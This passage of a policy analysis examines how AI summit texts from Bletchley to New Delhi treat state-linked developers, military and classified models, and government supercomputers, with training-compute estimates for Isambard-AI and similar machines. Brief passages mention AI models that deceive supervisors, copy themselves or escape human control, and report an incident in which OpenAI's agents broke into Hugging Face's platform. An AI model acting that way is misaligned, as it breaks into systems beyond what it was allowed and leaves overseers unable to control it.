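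The institute has published Falcon models, and its chief executive, Ray O Johnson, told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi focuses on research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The institute does not appear to have published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, which was to include thresholds and a plan for what to do at each one. METR counts twelve companies with published frameworks, including G42, the other signatory from the UAE, but apparently not the institute.

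In the institute's defence, the commitments cover only frontier models, and Falcon may no longer qualify. But the institute told the UK government it was committed to releasing its models openly, which would make a framework particularly useful. A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so the decision in paragraph IV has to come before release.

#### G42

G42 is harder to classify. It is a company, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and the UAE's national security adviser. G42 started in 2018 under the sheikh's Royal Group, and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala bought a stake in 2020, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. A UAE government council launched the investment company MGX in 2024 with G42 and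 Mubadala as founding partners, the UAE Embassy (2024) wrote.

G42 also has American shareholders. The investment firm Silver Lake put in $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on the board. The company rarely discloses figures for investments in its equity, so "state-linked" is a safer description than "state-owned".

G42 (2025) published its safety framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. It announced a governance board, independent audits and thresholds that cover biological and cyber risks. As written, this is a good response to paragraphs II and VI. The weak point is again the home government. G42's chairman is also the national security adviser, so he would be an obvious person for the company to tell if it found that one of its models threatened national security.

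Some outside oversight of G42 comes from the United States. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that the company agreed to build a system that lets American officials check whether anyone is using its data centres in breach of US export rules. The system tracks access to computers rather than dangerous abilities in models, so it does not replace the oversight in the Seoul text. But it shows that a state-linked developer will accept monitoring by a foreign government in return for something it badly wants, in this case American chips.

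TNW also relays a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale alone would not change G42's home government, which depends on where the company is headquartered.

### BharatGen and the New Delhi commitments

A third public developer, India's BharatGen, did not sign the Seoul commitments but joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *What Is BharatGen?*, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public university, fully owns and runs the foundation behind it.

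*Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen*, from India's Department of Science and Technology, puts the project's public funding at ₹235 crore from the department and ₹1,058 crore from the IT ministry. The total is ₹12.93 billion, or roughly $140 million. The IT ministry's top official, who put his ministry's share slightly lower, at ₹988.6 crore, called the project "completely government-funded" in The Tribune.

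BharatGen's models are not yet near the frontier. Its text model Param-1 has 2.9 billion parameters, and the Seoul commitments would not have covered it even if BharatGen had signed them. The IT ministry is paying for models of around a trillion parameters.

The New Delhi commitments consist only of the two promises on usage data and language testing. The minister who announced them counted up to four, mostly by repeating the second, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows. The usage data should help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. In *The Big Picture* (2026), The Asia Group gives the next summit as the deadline and expects developers to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire.

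Developers will work with governments and local groups on datasets and benchmarks for the language tests, but remain free to choose their own tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

Such tests are at an early stage. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, point out that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating an English test isn't enough, because a translated health test could miss the questions about tuberculosis that people in India ask. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the promise but want independent evaluators to do some of the testing.

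A state developer can keep both promises almost as well as a private one. BharatGen, which has demonstrated an advice service for farmers on WhatsApp, could count what farmers ask about and test the answers in Marathi or Tamil. It might be tempted to make the service look popular, but a company might be too. The developers promised no thresholds, no halt to development and no confidential reports to an overseer, so the state is not left overseeing itself. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Nolan that dangers from child safety to loss of control were discussed urgently in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome".

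### Signatories that supply defence ministries

A privately owned developer can still have close ties to its government. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models".

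The Seoul commitments apply to all of a signatory's frontier models, whoever the customer is, with no exception for military or secret models. Under Paragraph I, developers should also consider the setting in which people will use a model, so a version tuned for soldiers arguably needs its own risk assessment.

It is harder to establish whether the companies' own frameworks cover these versions. Anthropic built some models only for US national security customers, and people outside classified settings cannot use them. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) states that they "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". This addresses testing, but not whether Anthropic publishes the results or applies the rest of its framework to these models. The weapons threshold in its July 2026 policy depends on what a model can do, so a secret model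 with the relevant ability should cross it just as a public one would.

The same policy has a threshold for AI that could carry out sabotage, a danger that Anthropic writes may come to apply to government systems "down the line". Agencies had been using Claude Gov for a year by then, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the product, that it could run in top-secret settings. Anthropic's statement is compatible with this use, because the threshold concerns AI that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets. But only someone with a security clearance could check whether an agency has reached that point.

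OpenAI's position is less clear. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says it keeps full control of the safeguards around its models in classified use, runs the models only in the cloud, involves security-cleared staff and does not supply models without safety training. It also sets three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit.

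The announcement doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework OpenAI cited when it signed at Seoul. The red lines limit what the Pentagon may do with a model, while a safety framework deals with what the model could do regardless of who uses it. OpenAI and the Pentagon could respect all three red lines even if the model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. The framework may well apply to the classified version, but the announcement does not establish this.

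Paragraph VII also works badly for secret models. The developer can keep the details from the public and share them with its home government, but that government is also the customer, and it may want weaker safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites records, obtained through a lawsuit, showing that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Refusing dangerous requests is one of a model's main safeguards. The military may have had a good reason, since a model that will not discuss explosives is useless to a bomb disposal team. Even so, the developer would be reporting weak safeguards to the same government that had asked for fewer refusals.

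One agency could buy models while another checks them, but it is uncertain how far the US keeps these roles apart. Tucker (August 2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep federal contracts coming. Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

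But a private developer can still refuse its government. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for classified work, which OpenAI and xAI had accepted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By September the Pentagon was preparing to take all its classified work off Anthropic's models, so Anthropic lost an important customer by refusing. If the head of the imagined British laboratory refused the same request, the minister could appoint someone else and continue using the same model.

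## The wording that leaves out military and government AI

The developers who signed the Seoul commitments made no exception for military or secret models, but governments did in some of their own texts. The Paris signatories excluded military AI outright. At Seoul, governments applied certain clauses only to systems on the market or open to the public. Ministers there also described AI-assisted weapons as a danger from "non-state actors", meaning people and groups not acting for a government.

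These limits matter less than they seem to, because even within them governments promised nothing about their own AI. Without the Paris footnote, the statement would cover military AI but still contain no commitments for armies. The wording does show which AI the drafters had in mind, though, and if a later summit made stronger promises in the same terms, the wording would determine which AI those promises covered.

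### The Paris footnote

A footnote to the title of the Paris statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

The note already appeared in the Élysée draft of 7 February 2025, which the secretariat of the Council of the EU circulated to national delegations three days before the summit opened. In the Élysée's final text, the drafters added two more footnotes and rewrote a sentence on AI governance but left this note unchanged.

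Readers can easily miss the wording that leaves out military and government AI. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has no footnotes, so someone who read only that copy would assume that the statement covered all AI.

"Civil" applications can include government ones, so the footnote covers a welfare ministry's chatbot but not an army's targeting software. Intelligence agencies are harder to place because many are civilian bodies whose work serves national security, and the signatories did not define "civil".

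### Whether earlier summits had excluded military AI

The Bletchley Declaration does not support the footnote's claim about previous summits. In the UK government's published text, "civil" occurs only in "civil society", and "military" and "defence" do not occur. The governments limited one clause, a call for transparency, to "private actors", but that separates private from public AI rather than civil from military. The three government texts from Seoul do not exclude military AI either.

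The discussions at Bletchley were closer to the French account. In August 2023 the British MP Darren Jones predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that the military side of AI would be "off the agenda" if China attended, which it did. According to the UK chair's summary, military use was not the main subject on either day, although participants noted it as a risk. The UK and other countries also welcomed a separate summit on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted that February.

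A month after the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons concluded that the summit "did not cover defence" (quoted in Computer Weekly). The criticism came up again when the Lords debated the committee's report in April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

The footnote is therefore roughly right about the agenda but wrong about the texts. The Lords committee had encouraged ministers to apply the Bletchley principles to AI in defence. If the declaration had covered only civil AI, the obvious reply was that it did not apply. Instead, the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) called the principles "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's approach and undertook to look at ways of applying them "more explicitly". That was a weak commitment, but the host of the first summit still treated its declaration as relevant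 to armed forces a year before the French drafters wrote that the series had always been civil.

The best support for the French claim is indirect. According to the text published by the Australian government, the leaders at Seoul welcomed a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. For the purposes of the resolution, that phrase covers only non-military systems. The leaders used almost the same phrase in their declaration but did not adopt the definition, and welcoming the resolution did not by itself limit the declaration to non-military AI.

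India co-chaired the Paris summit, so its officials knew the civil-only wording when they prepared the next summit, but they left it out. Neither the final New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, nor the draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has a civil-only clause or mentions military AI. On a plain reading, the New Delhi text covers AI in general, including its use by armies. A defence ministry could reply that the Paris footnote described a standing practice that did not need repeating.

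### "Commercially or publicly available"

Instead of explicitly excluding military and government AI, the governments at the Seoul summit referred in three places to AI systems that are "commercially and publicly available" or "commercially or publicly available". This wording leaves out classified models that a government builds for itself, as well as models that a company uses only internally, for instance to write its own code.

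A model that a company sells only to security agencies, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, is a borderline case. It is commercial in the sense that the agencies pay for it, but ordinary customers cannot buy it.

| Seoul text | Subject of the clause | Only available systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, paragraph 3 | Responsibility of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI | No |
| Declaration, paragraph 6 | Rules that promote environmentally sustainable AI | Yes, "commercially and publicly" |
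| Statement of intent, paragraph 2 | Research, testing and guidance by safety institutes | Yes, "commercially and publicly" |
| Statement of intent, paragraph 2.4 | Possible sharing of information about models | No |
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2, first sentence | Governments' role in setting frameworks for managing risk | Yes, "commercially or publicly" |
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2, second sentence | Governments' role in promoting outside evaluation | No |
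| Ministerial Statement, paragraphs 1.2 and W3 | Work on thresholds for severe risk | No |
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.5 | Responsibility of developers for safety | No |
| Company commitments | All eight paragraphs | No |

Taken literally, "and" is stricter than "or". A model that a company sells only to banks is commercially but not publicly available, so it would meet the ministers' description but not the leaders'. The drafters probably didn't intend the difference, since "commercially and publicly available systems" can also mean systems of either kind, and the two groups met only a day apart.

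The phrase does little harm in the leaders' texts, where it appears in two clauses. One concerns the environment. In the other, the leaders praise the safety institutes for work the institutes were already doing, and commercial models were the easiest for them to test.

The phrase has more effect in the ministers' first sentence, on frameworks for managing risk, because that sentence is the closest the Seoul governments came to describing regulation. In the next sentence, on outside evaluation, the ministers left the phrase out and referred to models "developed in our jurisdictions".

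The second sentence seems to come from the testing statement from the leaders' session at Bletchley, published by the UK government. In it, governments recognised an "increasing role" in evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries". This wording also isn't limited to commercial models. The Seoul ministers kept most of it but weakened the role from seeing that evaluations took place to promoting them, and only for models that could pose severe risks.

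Oddly, if Los Alamos trained a frontier model and kept it secret, the US would have recognised a role in encouraging outsiders to test the model but no role in setting rules for its risks. The ministers described the models afresh in the second sentence, which makes it harder to argue that the limit carries over from the first, even though both are in the same paragraph.

The wording leaves a similar gap for models that companies use only internally. At Seoul, the developers promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. The ministers did mention "design" and "development", so their frameworks could cover the training of a model that is later sold. But if a company kept its strongest model for its own researchers, it would be bound by its own voluntary promises, while its government would have recognised no role in regulating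 that model. During training, even the company may not know whether it will sell the model or keep it for internal use.

### Help to "non-state actors"

The Seoul ministers described the weapons risk more narrowly than the G7 had. In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 asked developers to consider how AI could make weapons easier to develop, "including for non-state actors", a wording that also covers states. Seven months later, the ministers at Seoul wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. A model that gave the same help to a government's weapons laboratory would not fit that description.

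The governments at Bletchley wrote of "intentional misuse" without saying who might commit it. The British hosts mostly had private attackers in mind. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, lists misuse by a "bad actor" as one of two main risks and mentions the need to combat misuse by non-state actors. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), participants in a session on misuse discussed how GPT-4 and similar models made attacks slightly easier for "less sophisticated bad actors". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* covers the same risk under the heading "AI Misuse, Primarily Among Non-state Actors".

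This emphasis makes sense because a government with a chemical weapons programme already employs chemists, whereas a small group may lack anyone who knows how to start. States that have joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions have also given up these weapons in law, and the ministers cited both conventions in the same paragraph.

These are reasons to put non-state actors first, but the ministers named nobody else. Some governments have few experts and could gain as much from a model as a terrorist group could. A well-staffed laboratory might gain from a model that could design a new agent, even if that model were useless to a beginner. Three months before Seoul, British defence officials had already warned in their reply to the Lords that "certain nations and groups" might misuse AI in illegal or unsafe ways.

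The wording could also affect how people test models. Evaluators asking whether a model helps a non-state group will study people with little training and modest equipment. Their results may show very little about what the same model could do for a team of government scientists.

The ministers named no particular user when they warned of their other main risk, models with the ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", including by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. A navy's model could do this just as a company's could. The "non-state" wording therefore excludes states only from the account of weapons risk.

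### Exclusions in EU, Council of Europe and UN texts

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "where and in so far" as a system meets that description, "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the provision, includes a separate clause protecting member states' powers over national security.

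ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) records that the European Commission's original proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Legislators widened the exclusion by adding defence and national security. They also dropped the word "developed", which could have exempted a system because it was developed for the military, even after a city council had started to use it.

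The Act's recital 24, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, justifies the military exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework". Under the recital, a provider that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must still comply with the Act, as must an organisation that uses a military system for other purposes.

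National security, which the Act excludes, can be hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog. A police unit that uses AI to look for terrorists might reasonably claim to be serving both.

Article 3 of the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, treats national security differently from national defence. In the wording SecurityWeek quotes, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, while matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope". A government may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but it does not have that option for its army's weapons.

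The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security activities on the condition that they are consistent with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions, as the European Commission (2025) explains. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this provision a "blanket exemption", which is a little too strong. The Commission traces the convention's defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949.

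The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion resembles the Seoul phrase but is narrower, because a secret system that an agency already uses is available for use, even though the public cannot get it. The convention would cover such a system unless the national security or defence exclusion applied.

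When the UN General Assembly set the terms for its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI in August 2025, it limited both to the non-military domain. The Paris signatories had earlier reaffirmed their commitment to starting the panel and the dialogue.

The EU and Council of Europe rules cover civil AI used by governments. The AI Act's definitions of AI providers and deployers include public authorities, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the convention as covering activities by "both public and private actors". A benefits office that uses AI to assess claims can have legal duties under either set of rules, but it has none under the summit texts.

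### One model, two customers

Suppose a company trains a frontier model once and sells copies to a hospital group and a defence ministry. The hospitals use it to summarise patient records, and the ministry uses it to help plan air strikes. The Paris formula covers the hospitals' use but not the ministry's. It is less clear whether it covers the training run, which took place before either customer used the model.

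Critics of the civil–military line can argue that it fails when both customers use the same model. Training largely determines whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, can break into computer networks or tends to deceive its supervisors, and both customers receive these traits in the same weights. A thief could copy the same weights from the ministry as from the hospitals, and a model that escapes human control is still dangerous if its owner was an army. A text therefore cannot exclude the core of the military product without also leaving the hospitals' product unchecked.

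Under the G7's Hiroshima Code, developers are to test for offensive cyber abilities while "bearing in mind" that these can be useful for defence and might belong in a system. The same ability to find a weakness in software can help a bank repair it or a cyber command exploit it.

The reply is that the exclusion was meant to separate uses, not models. An army and a bakery can buy the same lorry, and different rules can apply to carrying ammunition and delivering bread without anyone deciding whether the lorry itself is military. Similarly, the developer can test the shared model once because it has civilian customers, and the ministry is then responsible for how it uses its copy.

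The UK government took a similar position on autonomous weapons. In its reply to the Lords, it rejected a definition based on what a system could do, because this might include systems whose controls prevented them from acting autonomously. It wanted people to judge the controls and the outcomes instead. But the government also said in the reply that it could not easily total its defence spending on AI, because AI is a "general-purpose enabling technology" spread through larger programmes. Although the difficulty was in separating AI from other equipment rather than military AI from civil AI, it suggests that sorting AI by use will require a lot of difficult bookkeeping.

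Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a copy of its model to an army keeps the duties it has because of its civilian sales. Article 2(3) leaves out only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a product with mixed purposes stays inside the law. The exclusion also refers only to AI *systems*, while the Act has separate duties for companies that put general-purpose *models* on the EU market. The Paris footnote has none of this detail, and its signatories could reasonably disagree about whether training a model for both civilian and military customers counts as a "civil application".

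The reply is weaker if the ministry changes its copy. Once the ministry retrains the model to refuse fewer requests, the civilian test results no longer apply to the version in use. The EU exclusion would cover that version, since it serves only military purposes and the exclusion applies to systems "with or without modification". The company's Seoul promises might still cover the new version if the company made the changes itself, but no summit promise would cover changes made by the ministry's own engineers.

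When a state trains a model only for its armed forces, no commercial sale brings the model under the AI Act, and no company's voluntary commitments cover it. The Act would apply only once someone used the model for another purpose, and that user might be a criminal if the weights were stolen.

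## Computing power in the texts and in government hands

A state that trains a model for its own forces needs a very large computer, and several of the governments at the summits own or are buying one. In mid-October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the University of Bristol awarded the contract for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the UK government is paying for. The university had first proposed 3,000 chips (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). The technology department asked for the largest machine that the site's 5-megawatt power supply allowed, and the final design has 5,448 chips.

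Governments made no promise at the summits to report such machines, and on this subject they asked no more of developers than of themselves.

### Where compute appears in the texts

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, does not contain the words "compute", "hardware" or "infrastructure". The nearest phrase is "the acceleration of investment in technology", which the governments gave as a reason to study the risks urgently. They defined frontier AI by what a model can do, so they did not need a compute figure.

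The Hiroshima Code mentions computers only as things to protect. Developers should secure their servers and test whether a model could interfere with critical infrastructure. Under the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they should also make it possible to trace the "datasets, processes, and decisions" behind a system. A developer could include the size of its training run in those records, but it can follow the Code without doing so.

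The developers at Seoul listed several ways to define a threshold, including a model's capabilities, estimates of risk and the setting in which people use it. The list, which AGORA reproduces, does not mention compute, although "other relevant risk factors" could include it. There is a good case for leaving compute out, because the ability to help someone make a nerve agent is itself dangerous, while a large number of FLOP is only a rough sign that a model might have that ability. But a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, whereas it can measure a model's abilities only once there is a model to test.

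In a passage about the environment, the Seoul ministers encouraged "efforts by companies" to use low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres, according to the text on the Australian government website. They left out ministries and national laboratories, which also run data centres. The leaders' annex from the day before suggests that governments may set up "shared technical resources" for safety science, which could include computer time.

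By the Paris summit, signatories were treating compute as a resource to share and its energy use as a subject to study. The Public Interest AI platform was meant to support compute. The energy observatory may end up collecting electricity figures from both state and commercial data centres, but no signatory promised to supply any.

In the New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the governments wrote of "AI resources" and "AI research infrastructure" but did not use the word "compute". They also recognised AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration, and 25 that endorsed the separate charter on access to AI resources.

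Access is a reasonable priority for most of the 92. A country with a few hundred GPUs has more to gain from using someone else's computing power than from a global count of it. But a count would also help a government looking to borrow capacity, by showing who has it.

### The American and European thresholds

Governments could have put numbers into these texts, because the United States put them into a domestic order the same week. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 released the Hiroshima Code. The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on 1 November, the date of the Bletchley Declaration.

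Section 4.2 of the order directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the training, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by very fast links and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

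It is less clear whether these duties reached the government's own machines. The duty on models applied to "companies", while the duty on clusters also applied to "other organizations or entities", which in ordinary English would include a federal laboratory. But the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, whose definition of a "person" includes state and local governments but doesn't mention federal agencies. The reports also went to the federal government, which presumably already had this information about its own supercomputers. The question is harder still for most of the Energy Department's laboratories, because private contractors operate them on the government's behalf.

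The point became moot when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed rules. AGORA's entry, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the order as defunct. It also classes the order as applying mainly to the government, which is fair because many sections instruct federal agencies. However, the drafters aimed the compute rule mainly at industry.

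The EU's threshold is ten times lower and applies only to models. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception.

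Public authorities can be providers under the Act, so a French ministry that trained a chatbot above the threshold and offered it to the public would have to notify the Commission, just as a company would. It would not have to notify the Commission about a model it built and used solely for scientific research, and the Act's military exclusion would probably exempt a purely military project too.

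Under Article 51, the duty begins when somebody trains a large enough model, and it falls on the model's provider. Owning a supercomputer creates no duty for a state or a company, so of the two rules, only the American one would have produced a list of machines.

### Machines that governments have disclosed

Governments already publish a good deal about their computers without having promised to. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* reproduces the top of the June 2025 TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Public money paid for nine of the first eleven machines. The exceptions are Eagle, owned by Microsoft, and HPC6, owned by the Italian energy company Eni.

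The US Energy Department has the top three, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy belong to EuroHPC's network, through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers. Isambard-AI came eleventh and held that place in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The ranking overstates governments' dominance because AI companies rarely enter their own clusters.

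The TOP500 test also measures the wrong kind of speed for AI. It uses 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about sixteen digits and suit physical simulations. AI training can use much coarser 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process far faster. Isambard-AI reached 216.5 petaflops in the test, where one petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second. The university advertises over 21 exaflops, or 21,000 petaflops, of "AI performance" for the same machine. A government could report either number truthfully, so a figure for state compute means little without the precision used.

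#### The United States and the EU

The US government is adding to its computing power through the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that President Trump launched in November 2025. His order, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, directs the Energy Secretary to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services on a platform "capable of supporting large-scale model training". It also gives the secretary 90 days to identify the federal computing resources available for the mission. This partial inventory is meant for internal planning rather than for other governments to read.

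A month earlier, the Energy Department and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Companies are to share the investment and the use, so "state-owned" may be a poor description of Solstice.

The European Commission announced plans on a similar scale at the Paris summit. On 11 February 2025, the date of the Paris statement, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Public and private investors would pay for the gigafactories together.

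#### China

China's national computing network connects data centres in eight regional hubs, many of them in the west, where electricity is cheaper. China publishes a national total for computing capacity instead of a list of the state's computers. Its industry ministry put AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops in mid-2025. That total combines data centres of state telecoms companies and local governments with those of private firms such as Alibaba, so it doesn't show how much the state controls. China has also stopped entering its fastest supercomputers in the TOP500, and outside experts have long believed that at least two of them would rank near the top.

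#### Classified and rented capacity

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California publishes El Capitan's speed and number of chips, so outsiders can calculate what the supercomputer could train. They cannot find out what it has trained, because the laboratory has moved it to a classified network, where its main job is to simulate nuclear weapons.

Even the hardware that intelligence agencies use is largely secret, and no government at the summits has published a total for its classified compute. Agencies also rent computing power. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to build nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for US government customers, part of it for top-secret work. That is about 260 times the power limit of Isambard-AI's site. Because Amazon will own the buildings and the chips, a count of state-owned machines would exclude this capacity, although it may well become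 the most important that the US government uses.

### How large a model Isambard-AI could train

Isambard-AI is a good machine for a worked example because its specifications are public. The calculation requires the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed a real training run achieves, and the run's length.

Dividing the advertised 21 exaflops by 5,448 chips gives about 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. This is too high for a typical training run. It matches Nvidia's rating for calculations that use 8-bit numbers and skip zeros, each of which doubles the rated speed. The rating for 16-bit numbers without skipping zeros is about 10^15.

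Chips also spend much of a long training run waiting for data or for one another. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' rated speed when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so 40% is a realistic assumption for a skilled team. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds.

- Rated speed of the whole machine: 5,448 × 10^15 ≈ 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- Speed achieved at 40%: about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second
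- Total over 90 days: about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 1.7 times the EU threshold and about a sixth of the American one. It is also close to outside estimates of around 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the Bletchley summit. The UK, which hosted the summit, could therefore now do a training run of about that size in a single quarter. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the total, if the team could make it work.

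The table applies the same assumptions to three larger machines. JUPITER has the same type of chip as Isambard-AI, and El Capitan's AMD chips have almost the same 16-bit rating. The row for Solstice is an underestimate, because a Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast.

| Machine | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 53 | 531 |
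| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 12 | 121 |
| El Capitan, US | about 44,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 | 66 |
| Solstice, US (announced 2025) | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3 | 29 |

The American rule for clusters would not have covered some of these. Isambard-AI's 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second is about an eighteenth of the 10^20 threshold, and its advertised figure is a fifth. El Capitan reaches about 4.4 × 10^19 with 16-bit numbers, less than half the threshold, yet on these assumptions it could train a 10^26 model in a little over two months. India's target of 100,000 GPUs might nominally add up to 10^20, but the chips are in many data centres, most of them private, and the rule applied only to machines at a single site.

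### Whether 10^26 is still the right comparison

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Before this disclosure, a sixth of 10^26 FLOP would have seemed well short of the frontier.

This brings state machines closer to the frontier than the old threshold suggested, though how close is unclear. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would fit Kaplan's description but need more than five times the compute of the 90-day run on Isambard-AI. Some Claude models used much less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. The statement also covers only "most" models, and the commenter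 Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

The post calls the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since a dangerous model might come from a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Isambard-AI supports this worry. The space for its data centre was about 550 square metres of a car park, and the university compares the result to four large shipping containers. An inspector would probably struggle to identify it from a satellite photograph. But the machine needed more than 5,000 advanced chips from one supplier, and sales records are easier to trace than a small site is to spot.

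One response is to lower the threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, a figure the 90-day run would exceed. He argued that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on 10^26 alone. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

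Another option is to measure something other than compute. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that AI laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss could cover an efficient model that a limit on compute would miss. As Kaplan notes, though, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Pachocki proposes that laboratories limit themselves, and a state laboratory could join on the same terms, since loss doesn't depend on who owns the computer.

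### What the calculation leaves out

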